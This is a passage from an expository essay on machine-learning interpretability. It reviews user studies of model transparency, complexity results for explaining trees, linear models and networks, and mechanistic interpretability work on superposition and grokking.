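With one bathroom, the same apartment would have a predicted price of $816,000. The formula adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms in the same small space, which no sensible buyer would pay. Someone who can see the coefficient of 350,000 has the information to spot the problem. Yet people who saw the coefficients deviated less from the model's prediction than people who did not.

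The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who had any model estimated the price less accurately than people who had none.

The three later experiments varied the set-up:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw coefficients correct the three-bathroom price less? |
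|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment themselves before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's output, and half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

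The effect is small. The variance figures that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published imply an average gap of roughly $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in the first experiment. But the effect appeared in three separate samples, and it conflicts with the common assumption that people who can see how a model works are better able to catch its mistakes.

### Why people missed the extra bathrooms

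Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is information overload, in which a screen full of coefficients distracts people from the apartment, so they overlook its odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while looking at their earlier guess of the model's output. Those who could see the short formula had guessed the output accurately, so their anchor was too high. Those who couldn't see it had often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so their anchor was lower.

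The third experiment made two changes. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, which made them look at each layout, and they could see their first estimate on the screen when they gave their final one. The gap between the groups disappeared, but the design can't show which change was responsible.

To separate these explanations, the team dropped the step in which people guessed the model's output from the fourth experiment. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the price less, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation. Other participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the gap between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms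 in 350 square feet, the gap was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

This fits the overload account, though "distraction" may be a better word than "overload" for the effect of a formula with three numbers. People who saw the warning were told about the odd layout and also asked to consider it when making predictions. Someone who had already noticed the three bathrooms but deferred to a formula that looked exact would have responded to that request. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can fix the problem, but not whether people had missed the bathrooms or had seen them and trusted the formula anyway.

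A pilot for the third experiment gives some evidence that people learn a short formula when they can see it. In that version, participants priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those with the visible two-input model gave first estimates that were already closer to the prediction. They had probably learned how much a bathroom added to the predicted price and begun to price apartments the same way. But someone who has learned the formula may no longer have an independent opinion to check it against.

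### Working through trees, rules and formulas

Pricing apartments involves both reading a model and judging a market. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the reading alone in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. Each person got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five inputs that had no meaning outside the experiment.

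The tree came as a diagram, and the other two models as worksheets with blanks to fill in and instructions to multiply across, then add down, and on how to enter the last step into a search engine. People first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case, which tests simulatability. They then said what the answer would be after a small change to one input.

| Model | Correct on the first case | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
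|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Pure guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues took this as support for the common belief that trees and logistic regressions are interpretable and neural networks are not. The ranking of the models matches that belief, but the scores are less reassuring because people who guess are right half the time. If everyone either did the sum correctly or guessed, a score of 64% for the logistic regression means that only about 27% of participants did the sum, even though the model had at most five inputs and participants had step-by-step instructions.

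The logistic regression was also not significantly easier to run than the network. The two differed clearly only on the second question, where people could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to redo them. Their answers about the network on that question were no better than chance. Following a worksheet seems to require little understanding of the function, so people can do it nearly as well for a small network as for a regression. Asking them what a change would do is a better test of whether they understand how the output depends on the inputs.

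The study also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on each case. The count can vary within one model. In an example tree, one case takes 17 operations and another takes 32 because it follows a longer path. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The counts for regressions and networks did not overlap, so the data cannot separate the effect of a model's size from that of its type.

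Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked at size more closely in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using sets of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand and attached them to invented stories about choosing meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They ran six experiments with 150 people each. Some varied the length of the rule sets (two, five or ten lines), and others varied the number of newly defined concepts or how often the same condition came up.

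Each extra line in a rule set slowed people by roughly one second, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two stories. Each new concept added about six seconds. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a combination of conditions in place than when it used a name defined elsewhere. This is a disadvantage for models with engineered inputs, like the $u$ and $v$ version of the credit formula, where a reader has to look up a definition before every step.

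Accuracy may have held up because of who was left in the sample. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and dropped everyone who did not get a full set of practice questions right, which left 367 of 900 recruits. Their result is therefore about people who could already read such rules, and longer rules mostly just took these people more time. Even they did worse when asked whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed, which is much the same question a rejected loan applicant needs to answer.

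For mathematical formulas, the kind of operation seems to matter more than the length. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, generated 1,000 random formulas and put questions about them in an online survey, which got 334 responses and 2,672 answers. One sample question gives the formula

$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)}$$

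and asks which of four numbers is closest to its value at $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$. (The answer is −41.) Others ask how a formula behaves as one input varies, for instance whether it stays within bounds. The team multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted a linear model to the result:

$$\text{readability} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

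Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and $n_c$ the number of times one of these operations acts directly on another. The linear part of the credit formula scores 73.5. Adding another weighted input would lower the score by 1.8 points, since that takes four symbols and two operations. Applying a sine to part of it would take off 4.1 points, and applying a square root directly to that sine would take off another 8.6.

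These penalties are consistent with Räz's view that complicated curves can make a function hard to understand even when it has few inputs. But they are rough, because Virgolin and colleagues fitted them to 73 averaged data points and they account for about half of the variation. The team also found its respondents largely through university departments and a mathematics forum, so the general public would probably have scored lower.

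### Readable models against hidden ones

In all three of these studies, every group saw some of the model's workings. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, included a group that saw none, and they recruited people who worked in the relevant fields. Their two studies had 168 participants each. Those from school education considered a model that predicts which students will fail, and those from real estate considered one that predicts which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

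Each participant saw one readable model, either a tree diagram or a linear formula, and one hidden model. Some of the hidden models came with SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Participants had to say how the model would classify a particular student or house, and which input most affected its predictions overall.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the readable models and the hidden ones on either task. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing. They disagreed about which input mattered most in the housing tree, with answers split 30, 24 and 20 among three candidates. Many people chose the input at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch. With the linear formula, 71 of 84 people named the same input.

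The result is weaker evidence against readable models than it looks. Every group, including those with a hidden model, saw a ranking of the inputs by importance. That ranking nearly answers the question about the most important input, and it helps people who know the field predict the model's output. A teacher who learns that a model relies mainly on first-year grades can guess what it will predict for a student with poor ones. Participants also answered each question only once per model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also report that some people thought they were being asked which input was most important for the student or house in front of them. The study does show that professionals can often predict a model's output from a short summary and their own knowledge, and that adding the formula did not noticeably improve their predictions.

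A more recent experiment also had mixed results. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six inputs. They then described each network to 340 lay participants using the weights of a linear model, a small decision tree, or a mixture of the two. The descriptions were approximations, and the researchers chose cases so that each description agreed with the network 90% of the time. Participants predicted the network's answers, sometimes with the description in view and sometimes from memory.

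Seeing the tree helped. With it in view, people were right 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine, compared with 64% for both without it. Seeing the weights made no significant difference on either dataset. The researchers suggest that people remember weights more easily than rules and so gain less from seeing them again. That may hold for wine, where people who had learned from weights got 72% right from memory, but it is less convincing for mushrooms, where they got only 66% right with the weights in view.

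Participants also had to change one input so that the network's answer would flip, which they found much harder. On the wine data, they succeeded 44% of the time after learning from weights and 27% after learning from rules. Some of these failures occurred because the weights and rules only approximate the network, so a change that flips the approximation's answer may not flip the network's. Showing people the fitted function itself would remove this source of error.

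The 2026 results refine the earlier findings without overturning them. People predicted a model's output more accurately from a small tree than from a weighted sum in Slack and colleagues' experiment, in the housing half of Bell and colleagues' study and on the mushroom data. But Bell and colleagues' participants were better at naming the most important input from the linear formula, and people who had learned the weights of the wine drinkers' network could flip its output more easily. A tree shows where one case ends up, while weights show which inputs count and in which direction. Interpretable models therefore suit different purposes, and a lender might sensibly publish a tree if it wants applicants to check a decision, or weights if it wants them to know what to improve.

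### Would experts, higher stakes or other tasks change the result?

Most of these participants were lay people, so the results are most relevant where lay people are the intended readers, as when a lender sends its formula to an applicant. The samples also overstate how well the public would do, because participants were screened for comprehension and people who receive a formula by post are not. Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned away another 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, for failing a simple comprehension test, and Lage and colleagues lost more than half of theirs.

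The objection is stronger for expert readers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that data scientists or specialists in a field might behave differently. The professionals in Bell and colleagues' study knew about schools or houses but not necessarily statistics, while the doctors and researchers who caught the asthma rule had both kinds of knowledge between them. They were also looking for faults and had as much time as they wanted. The asthma case was not a controlled experiment, but it is a good reason not to assume the apartment result applies to a team whose job is to examine a model.

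The stakes were also low. Participants in the first apartment experiment received a flat $2.50 however good their estimates were, and the teachers in Bell and colleagues' study had no real student to worry about. People spending their own money might have looked harder at a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. If inattention is the problem, higher stakes should reduce it, much as the red warning did. But many real decisions also get little attention, such as when an official reviews a fortieth file in one afternoon, and the experiments may be quite realistic for those decisions.

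The apartment experiments also used a single task and a single pair of models. The eight-input formula gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, because that number rises and falls with the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. As with the flu vaccination examples, such a weight can be correct and still look wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have put people off. People with the two-input model could see six facts that the model ignored, and may have thought it too crude. A different regression might have produced larger or smaller effects, but the finding that long formulas are hard to use does not depend on this regression alone.

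A more basic objection is that someone can understand a formula and still fail to use it. The apartment results support this. The people who saw the two-input formula predicted the model best, so by that measure they understood it best, yet they were among those who did least about its mistake. In Räz's terms, they had understanding *of* the model, but they lacked a habit of comparing it with the world. The three-bathroom apartment is therefore evidence against the assumption that understanding a model leads people to make better decisions with it. It doesn't show that people cannot understand a short formula.

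People can also predict a model's output without understanding the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding, and records how well people think they understand separately from how well they actually understand. Its experiment used a task in which neither background knowledge nor visual intuition could help, so anyone who beat chance must have learned something about the rule. Bell and colleagues' tasks did not rule out such help. Slack and colleagues' artificial data did, but their worksheets let people reach the right answer by following instructions.

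*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants played managers at a fictional bicycle-sharing company and had to draw five useful insights from the curves of a generalized additive model. This task is closer to what a scientist or a planner wants from a formula. But all the participants saw curves, and the experiment compared a model matched to the person's preferences with one chosen at random, so it does not measure how much showing the curves helps.

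The researchers in the apartment study did use the formula to find a fault in the model. They saw from the coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms when everything else stayed the same, so they designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. They note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The same three numbers that helped them predict where the model would fail slightly hindered people who were trying to judge what an apartment was worth. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them, and having users make their own estimate first.

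## How large can a written-out model grow before it stops answering questions?

The models in these experiments had at most eight inputs or ten lines of rules. Models in practical use are much larger, but anyone who has the parameters can still write them out in full.

Suppose an ensemble has 500 decision trees, each up to six yes-or-no questions deep. Each tree has up to $2^6 = 64$ leaves, the endpoints that hold its answers, so the ensemble has up to 32,000. A single case reaches one leaf per tree, after at most 3,000 questions in all. A person who answered one question a second could work out the output for that case in 50 minutes, but would still have little idea what the output would be for another case.

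For a neural network, the length of the formula is an even poorer guide. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their weighted sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. With two inputs, the boundary between these behaviours is a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. The boundaries of all the units together cut the plane into pieces, and within each piece the whole network is a single linear formula. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the maximum number of pieces for one layer of $k$ units on $d$ inputs, using a theorem that Zaslavsky proved in 1975:

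$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{k}{i}$$

A network with ten units and two inputs has 41 parameters and can produce 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 linear pieces. A network with a hundred units and ten inputs has 1,201 parameters and can produce about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$. Those 1,201 numbers would fit on a few sheets of paper, but reading the linear formulas for all the pieces, at one per second, would take about 600,000 years.

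These are maximums, so they show only how much behaviour a short formula can contain. A network reaches them only if its boundaries are in general position (with two inputs, no two lines parallel and no three through one point). The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) treats as a separate question how many pieces to expect in networks that people initialise and train in practice. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) mentions work by Hanin and Rolnick that bounds the average number of pieces over possible weights.

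### Rewriting a network as a tree

One can even turn a network into a model of a supposedly readable kind. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, starts from the fact that each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or blocks it. Whether the sum is positive is therefore a yes-or-no question, and once all these questions have answers, the rest of the calculation is linear. Here is a made-up credit network with two units, where $m$ is again the number of missed payments and $k$ is income in units of €10,000:

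$$z = \max(0,\ 2m - k) - \max(0,\ k - 3)$$

| Is $2m$ greater than $k$? | Is $k$ greater than 3? | Then $z$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $2m - 2k + 3$ |
| Yes | No | $2m - k$ |
| No | Yes | $3 - k$ |
| No | No | 0 |

The table is a decision tree with four leaves, and it gives every applicant exactly the same score as the network. For example, someone with two missed payments and an income of €30,000 falls in the second row, and both the table and the network give them a score of 1.

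Aytekin believes that such trees help to open the black box, and for very small networks they do. He trained a network with 13 parameters to reproduce the curve $y = x^2$. The equivalent tree had 16 leaves, but many could not be reached because their paths required $x$ to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32. Removing these left five straight lines. They show that the network missed the symmetry of the curve and that it continues in a straight line beyond the outermost boundaries, so at $x = 5$ it gives about 14.5 instead of 25.

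This benefit disappears quickly as networks grow. The number of leaves can double with each unit, so a first layer of 64 units gives $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Aytekin calls this intractable but hopes that pruning will help. By Zaslavsky's formula, removing the impossible branches could still leave up to 184 billion with ten inputs. One could also remove every branch that no training case reaches, but then the tree would have no answer for a new case that belonged on a removed branch. For networks that use smooth curves instead of ReLU, the exact tree is infinitely wide.

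A lender's ordinary tree tests one input at a time, for example whether income is above €40,000. The rewritten tree tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, so with ten inputs every test is a linear formula with up to ten weights. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) made the exact conversion faster and extended it to more types of network. They concede that the resulting trees are "possibly too complex to understand", and use them to compute importance scores for the inputs instead. The conversion may still be too slow for image tasks.

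In the other direction, *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* proves that a network can reproduce a decision diagram, a tree whose branches may merge again, with a number of units roughly proportional to the diagram's size. Lipton remarked that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network, and Aytekin's 13-parameter network is much easier to take in than a tree with a million leaves. Readability depends on how someone writes a function down, as with the $u$ and $v$ version of the credit formula.

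### What a fully known model can be asked

If every model can be written out, a better way to compare them is by how much work it takes to get answers from what is written. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this idea precise for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A small scorecard illustrates the questions they studied. Suppose a lender refuses anyone for whom

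$$3a + 2b + 2c + d \geq 5$$

where $a$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, $b$ if they have a low income, $c$ if they have several open loans and $d$ if they moved recently, and each is 0 otherwise. An applicant with the first three marks scores 7 and is refused.

The smallest change is the fewest inputs one would have to flip to change the output. Flipping the missed payment alone is enough here, because the score would then be 4. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's inputs that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. The missed payment and the low income together are a sufficient reason, because they already add up to 5, and no single input is sufficient by itself. Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a given output. With the missed payment fixed, six of the eight combinations of the other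 inputs lead to refusal.

With four inputs, anyone can answer all this by hand. Barceló and colleagues asked how fast the work grows with the model, and sorted the answers into standard classes:

- **Polynomial time:** the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square.
- **NP-complete:** a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time.
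- **coNP-complete:** the mirror image, where a computer can quickly check a counterexample but may have to search very long to establish that none exists.
- **$\Sigma_2^p$-complete:** even checking a proposed solution can require a search of the coNP kind.
- **#P-complete:** the task is to count all the solutions, which computer scientists widely believe to be harder still.

This ranking and the results below depend on conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, that almost everyone in the field accepts but nobody has proved. A perceptron here is a linear model with a cut-off, like the scorecard. The decision diagrams include decision trees.

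| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The network is never easier than the other two and is usually harder, so the table supports the common view on that point. But the linear model and the tree swap places in the last two rows, so neither is more readable in every case.

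The linear model does well on the first three questions because it is additive. A computer can sort the applicant's inputs by how much each contributes to the refusal, then take them in order, starting with the largest, until the output changes or is certain. Sorting doesn't help with counting, which resembles counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Counting is easy with a tree because its leaves don't overlap. With $n$ inputs, a leaf reached after testing $t$ different inputs covers $2^{n-t}$ cases, and a computer only has to add these numbers up. But finding the smallest sufficient reason in a tree may require searching exponentially many sets of inputs.

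Barceló and colleagues qualify the result for linear models in two ways. If the weights are small whole numbers, as on most scorecards, a computer can count completions quickly by keeping a table of running totals. For any weights, it can also approximate the count efficiently, which is impossible for networks under the usual assumptions. They also compared networks of different depths and found no difference in the standard complexity classes, since a few layers are enough to make the questions hard. But using a finer measure of difficulty, and with limits on the size of the weights, they found that finding the smallest change is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six.

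### Conditions on a tree path that don't matter

The path through a decision tree, which people often treat as the explanation of its output, can include unnecessary conditions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) show this in *On Explaining Decision Trees* with the rule "A or B". A tree for this rule has to test one of the two first. Suppose it tests A, outputs yes if A is true, and otherwise tests B. When A is false and B is true, the path lists two conditions, A = 0 and B = 1. But B = 1 is enough by itself, because the output would be yes whatever A was.

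If A is a missed payment, B is a low income and "yes" means refusal, this applicant's path is "no missed payments, low income, refuse". The applicant could reasonably conclude that their clean payment record had counted against them.

A better learning algorithm wouldn't remove the problem. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that every decision tree that exactly computes "at least one of these $m$ inputs is true" has a path with $m$ conditions where one would be enough. This holds for any order of questions, because the last input tested can always be the only true one.

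Such paths are common. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from algorithms designed to produce the best possible small trees, and found unneeded conditions on 55% to 75% of the paths. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe positions, and one of its paths checks five squares when two are enough to determine the answer. Another tree predicts whether someone will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two previous offences and no juvenile crimes, the path checks the juvenile record, although the number of offences and an age of at most 25 already determine the prediction. On some larger datasets, a path could have more than seven times as many unneeded inputs as needed ones.

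Software can easily remove unnecessary conditions from a path. It drops each condition in turn and checks whether any path to a different answer has become possible. If none has, it leaves the condition out. This takes polynomial time, and in the experiments the time was negligible. The result is a reason with nothing left to drop, but it may not be the shortest one, and finding the shortest is the problem listed as NP-complete in the table. For example, an applicant with all four marks on the scorecard reaches 5 through low income, open loans and a recent move, and dropping any of these breaks the guarantee. But the missed payment and low income alone also add up to 5.

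Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That goes rather far, since a simple program can repair the fault. The path is also a correct record of how the tree reached its answer, which is all someone needs to check for a clerical error. But a lender that publishes its tree has not yet told applicants why they were refused, because someone still has to run that program or do its work by hand.

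### Whether an input ever matters

An auditor usually cares less about one applicant than about all of them, and may want to know, for instance, whether sex ever changes a decision. Checking its weight in a linear formula doesn't always settle this, because an input with a nonzero weight may still never change a decision. Suppose a scorecard refuses everyone with at least 30 points, and its four yes-or-no inputs are worth 15, 10, 6 and 1. The last input matters only if the other three add up to exactly 29. Their possible totals are 0, 6, 10, 15, 16, 21, 25 and 31, so the last input never changes a decision.

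This example has only eight totals to check, but with 50 other inputs there could be about $10^{15}$. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use this link with sums to show that deciding whether an input of a linear model ever matters is coNP-complete. A computer can answer the same question for a decision tree in polynomial time. It compares every pair of leaves with different answers and checks whether a case that reaches one leaf could differ from a case that reaches the other in that input alone.

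Bassan and colleagues looked for the smallest set of inputs that determines the output in every case. This problem can be solved in polynomial time for trees but is coNP-complete for linear models. The ranking is reversed for the smallest sufficient reason in a single case. They see this as support for the intuition that a linear model's weights explain single decisions better than they explain the model's overall behaviour.

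A question about all cases can be easier than one about a single case, because a single case can have an exponential number of sufficient reasons from which nothing can be dropped, and the computer has to find the shortest. Bassan and colleagues prove that the model as a whole has only one such set. The computer can find it by starting with all the inputs and discarding each one that turns out not to matter, in any order. The question is also easier for all cases in neural networks, where it drops from $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for one case to coNP-complete for all cases.

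### Ensembles and additive models

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding the smallest change is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees and counting completions is #P-complete, although both take polynomial time for a single tree. Both problems remain hard even if every tree has a fixed small size, because the difficulty comes from combining the trees' votes.

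Having fewer trees does help, because a computer can then go through every combination of leaves. With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations. Three trees with 64 leaves each have up to about 262,000, which a computer can go through easily, but the 500 trees at the start of this section have up to about $10^{903}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Someone who already has a large forest can't always follow this advice, because *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* also proves that some forests become exponentially larger when rewritten with a small fixed number of trees.

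Linear models lose their advantage much sooner, since combining two of them is enough to make most of these questions hard. Suppose an ensemble approves an applicant only if both its members do. One approves if the applicant's points total at least 1,000 and the other if they total at most 1,000, so the ensemble approves only a total of exactly 1,000. Finding out whether any set of changes would get a rejected applicant approved then means determining whether any inputs add up to exactly that number, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. Both formulas are as readable as before, and a person could calculate any single output in a minute.

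*Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends the complexity approach to additive models. When every input is yes or no, each curve of a generalized additive model has only two points. The model is then linear, so the same questions are easy or hard as for perceptrons. If the model also includes terms for pairs of inputs, as Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model did, the contribution of one input depends on another, and a computer can no longer find the smallest change just by sorting.

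### Hard in the worst case

All these results concern the worst case. "NP-complete" means that no known method is fast for every model of a given kind, and the models that slow a method down may look nothing like those people train. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for the features of a model that determine how hard it is to explain in practice. They also don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

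The classes describe how the work grows with the model's size, not how much work a given model takes. A scorecard with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible cases, so a laptop can answer any question about it by trying them all. A formula short enough for a person to read is usually short enough to check this way. A computer can easily handle a tree with a million leaves in three of the table's four rows, but no person could take it in. People also struggle with questions that are easy for computers, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants did when they had to flip an answer by changing one input.

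A sufficient reason also has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur. In the earlier hospital model, these include patients who were admitted in the last three months but not in the last year. A reason may therefore contain conditions that are unnecessary for any real patient. Counting completions has a similar weakness, since it gives impossible combinations the same weight as common ones.

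Modern solvers can often handle problems that are hard in theory. Researchers have translated questions about tree ensembles into logical formulas or systems of inequalities and solved them with general-purpose programs. For neural networks, programs called verifiers try to prove that no input in a given range produces a given output. According to Bassan and colleagues' 2024 paper, the smallest set of input features that determines a network's output in all cases can be found with a number of verifier runs proportional to the number of features, though any single run may be slow. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single case can take a number of runs that grows exponentially.

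Such programs need the fitted function. An outsider who can only submit cases and see the outputs can't, in general, prove that two facts were enough for a refusal without trying every combination of the other inputs. With 50 other yes-or-no inputs, that would take about $10^{15}$ applications. Exposing a large model can therefore be useful even if no person can read it, as long as someone has the software and knows what to ask.

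## Why do a neural network's weights not explain its behaviour by themselves?

We can easily ask whether a missed payment ever changes a lender's decision because that input has a name, but the units inside a neural network, which researchers often call neurons, don't have names. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on a case and read every intermediate value, but nothing in the file identifies what the 300th neuron in the twentieth layer stands for. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that we know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but we don't know why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour we see.

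A single weight in a network also means less than a single weight in a regression. The small credit network from the previous section computed $z = \max(0,\ 2m - k) - \max(0,\ k - 3)$. The formula

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ 4m - 2k) - 3\max(0,\ \tfrac{1}{3}k - 1)$$

gives every applicant the same score, although every weight in it is different. One can also shuffle the neurons in a layer without changing the output, and a layer of 512 neurons has more possible orders than there are atoms in the universe. In a linear model whose inputs don't duplicate each other, changing a weight always changes some prediction. In a network, a weight has a meaning only in relation to the weights around it.

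### A chip with every transistor on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether complete data and good methods are enough to understand a system. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers know exactly how it works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. They simulated the chip running three video games, recorded the state of every transistor, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the recordings.

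One method was to remove transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with brain injuries. Almost half of the removals made no difference, and almost half stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred others stopped only one game. Each of these transistors carries out a tiny logical step that only one of the three games happens to depend on, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other methods found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found real patterns in the data but had not shown how the chip processes information.

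Critics replied that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Every program uses the same few kinds of transistor, whereas parts of the brain specialise, so removing part of a brain may be more informative. They also objected that a good scientist would form a hypothesis and design an experiment to test it, rather than stop after running a set of ready-made analyses. Both objections are fair, and the chip's history supports the second. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its wiring from photographs, and engineers can make sense of such wiring because they know to look for logic gates, registers and a clock.

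Complete data can lead to understanding, but only for someone who has the right concepts. Researchers who study neural networks can rerun a case and change any neuron as often as they like, which no brain scientist can do. But no engineer designed the parts of a trained network, so researchers have to work out what kinds of parts to look for.

### More concepts than neurons

Early studies of image networks suggested that a neuron does not always stand for one thing. One neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concludes that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

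This could happen in two ways, one much worse for a reader than the other. In the milder case, a network spreads its concepts over several neurons, which researchers call a distributed representation. Suppose one neuron holds "dog plus apple" and another holds "dog minus apple". Both respond to both concepts, but half their sum is "dog" and half their difference is "apple". As with the $u$ and $v$ version of the credit formula, someone who knows the definitions can undo this with algebra.

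In the worse case, called superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because the milder case can also produce polysemantic neurons.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that hold five concepts. The values of the two neurons are a point on a plane, and each concept is a direction on that plane. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". If each concept $j$ is active with strength $a_j$ in direction $d_j$, the strength that one reads for concept $i$ is

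$$d_i \cdot \sum_j a_j d_j = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other concepts. When only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and those for the other two concepts are −0.81. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for any reading below 0.4 removes all the interference. But when "dog" and "heart" are both active, their readings are only 0.19 each, and the reading for "apple" is 0.62. The same threshold would then remove both concepts that are present and let through "apple", which is absent.

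Superposition therefore works well if concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most things people write about. Anthropic's researchers trained a tiny network to store 400 features in 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, it stored more features than it had neurons, some in regular shapes such as the pentagon above.

If large networks do the same, their neuron values are a compressed record that one has to unpack. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of neuron values $h$ as a sum of entries from a long dictionary:

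$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training makes the sum match $h$ as closely as possible while keeping almost all the $z_j$ at zero. In 2023, Anthropic used this method to turn 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text. The features come without labels, so a person or another language model has to label each one by reading the passages in which it is active. The result also describes a close but inexact copy of the network.

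### One network taken apart

In the best-known case where researchers fully explained a network from its weights, the network added numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and they use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in a text. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7.

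The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these and failed on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, it began to answer the other pairs correctly, so it must have found a general method. It had roughly 225,000 weights, and none of them looked like a rule for addition.

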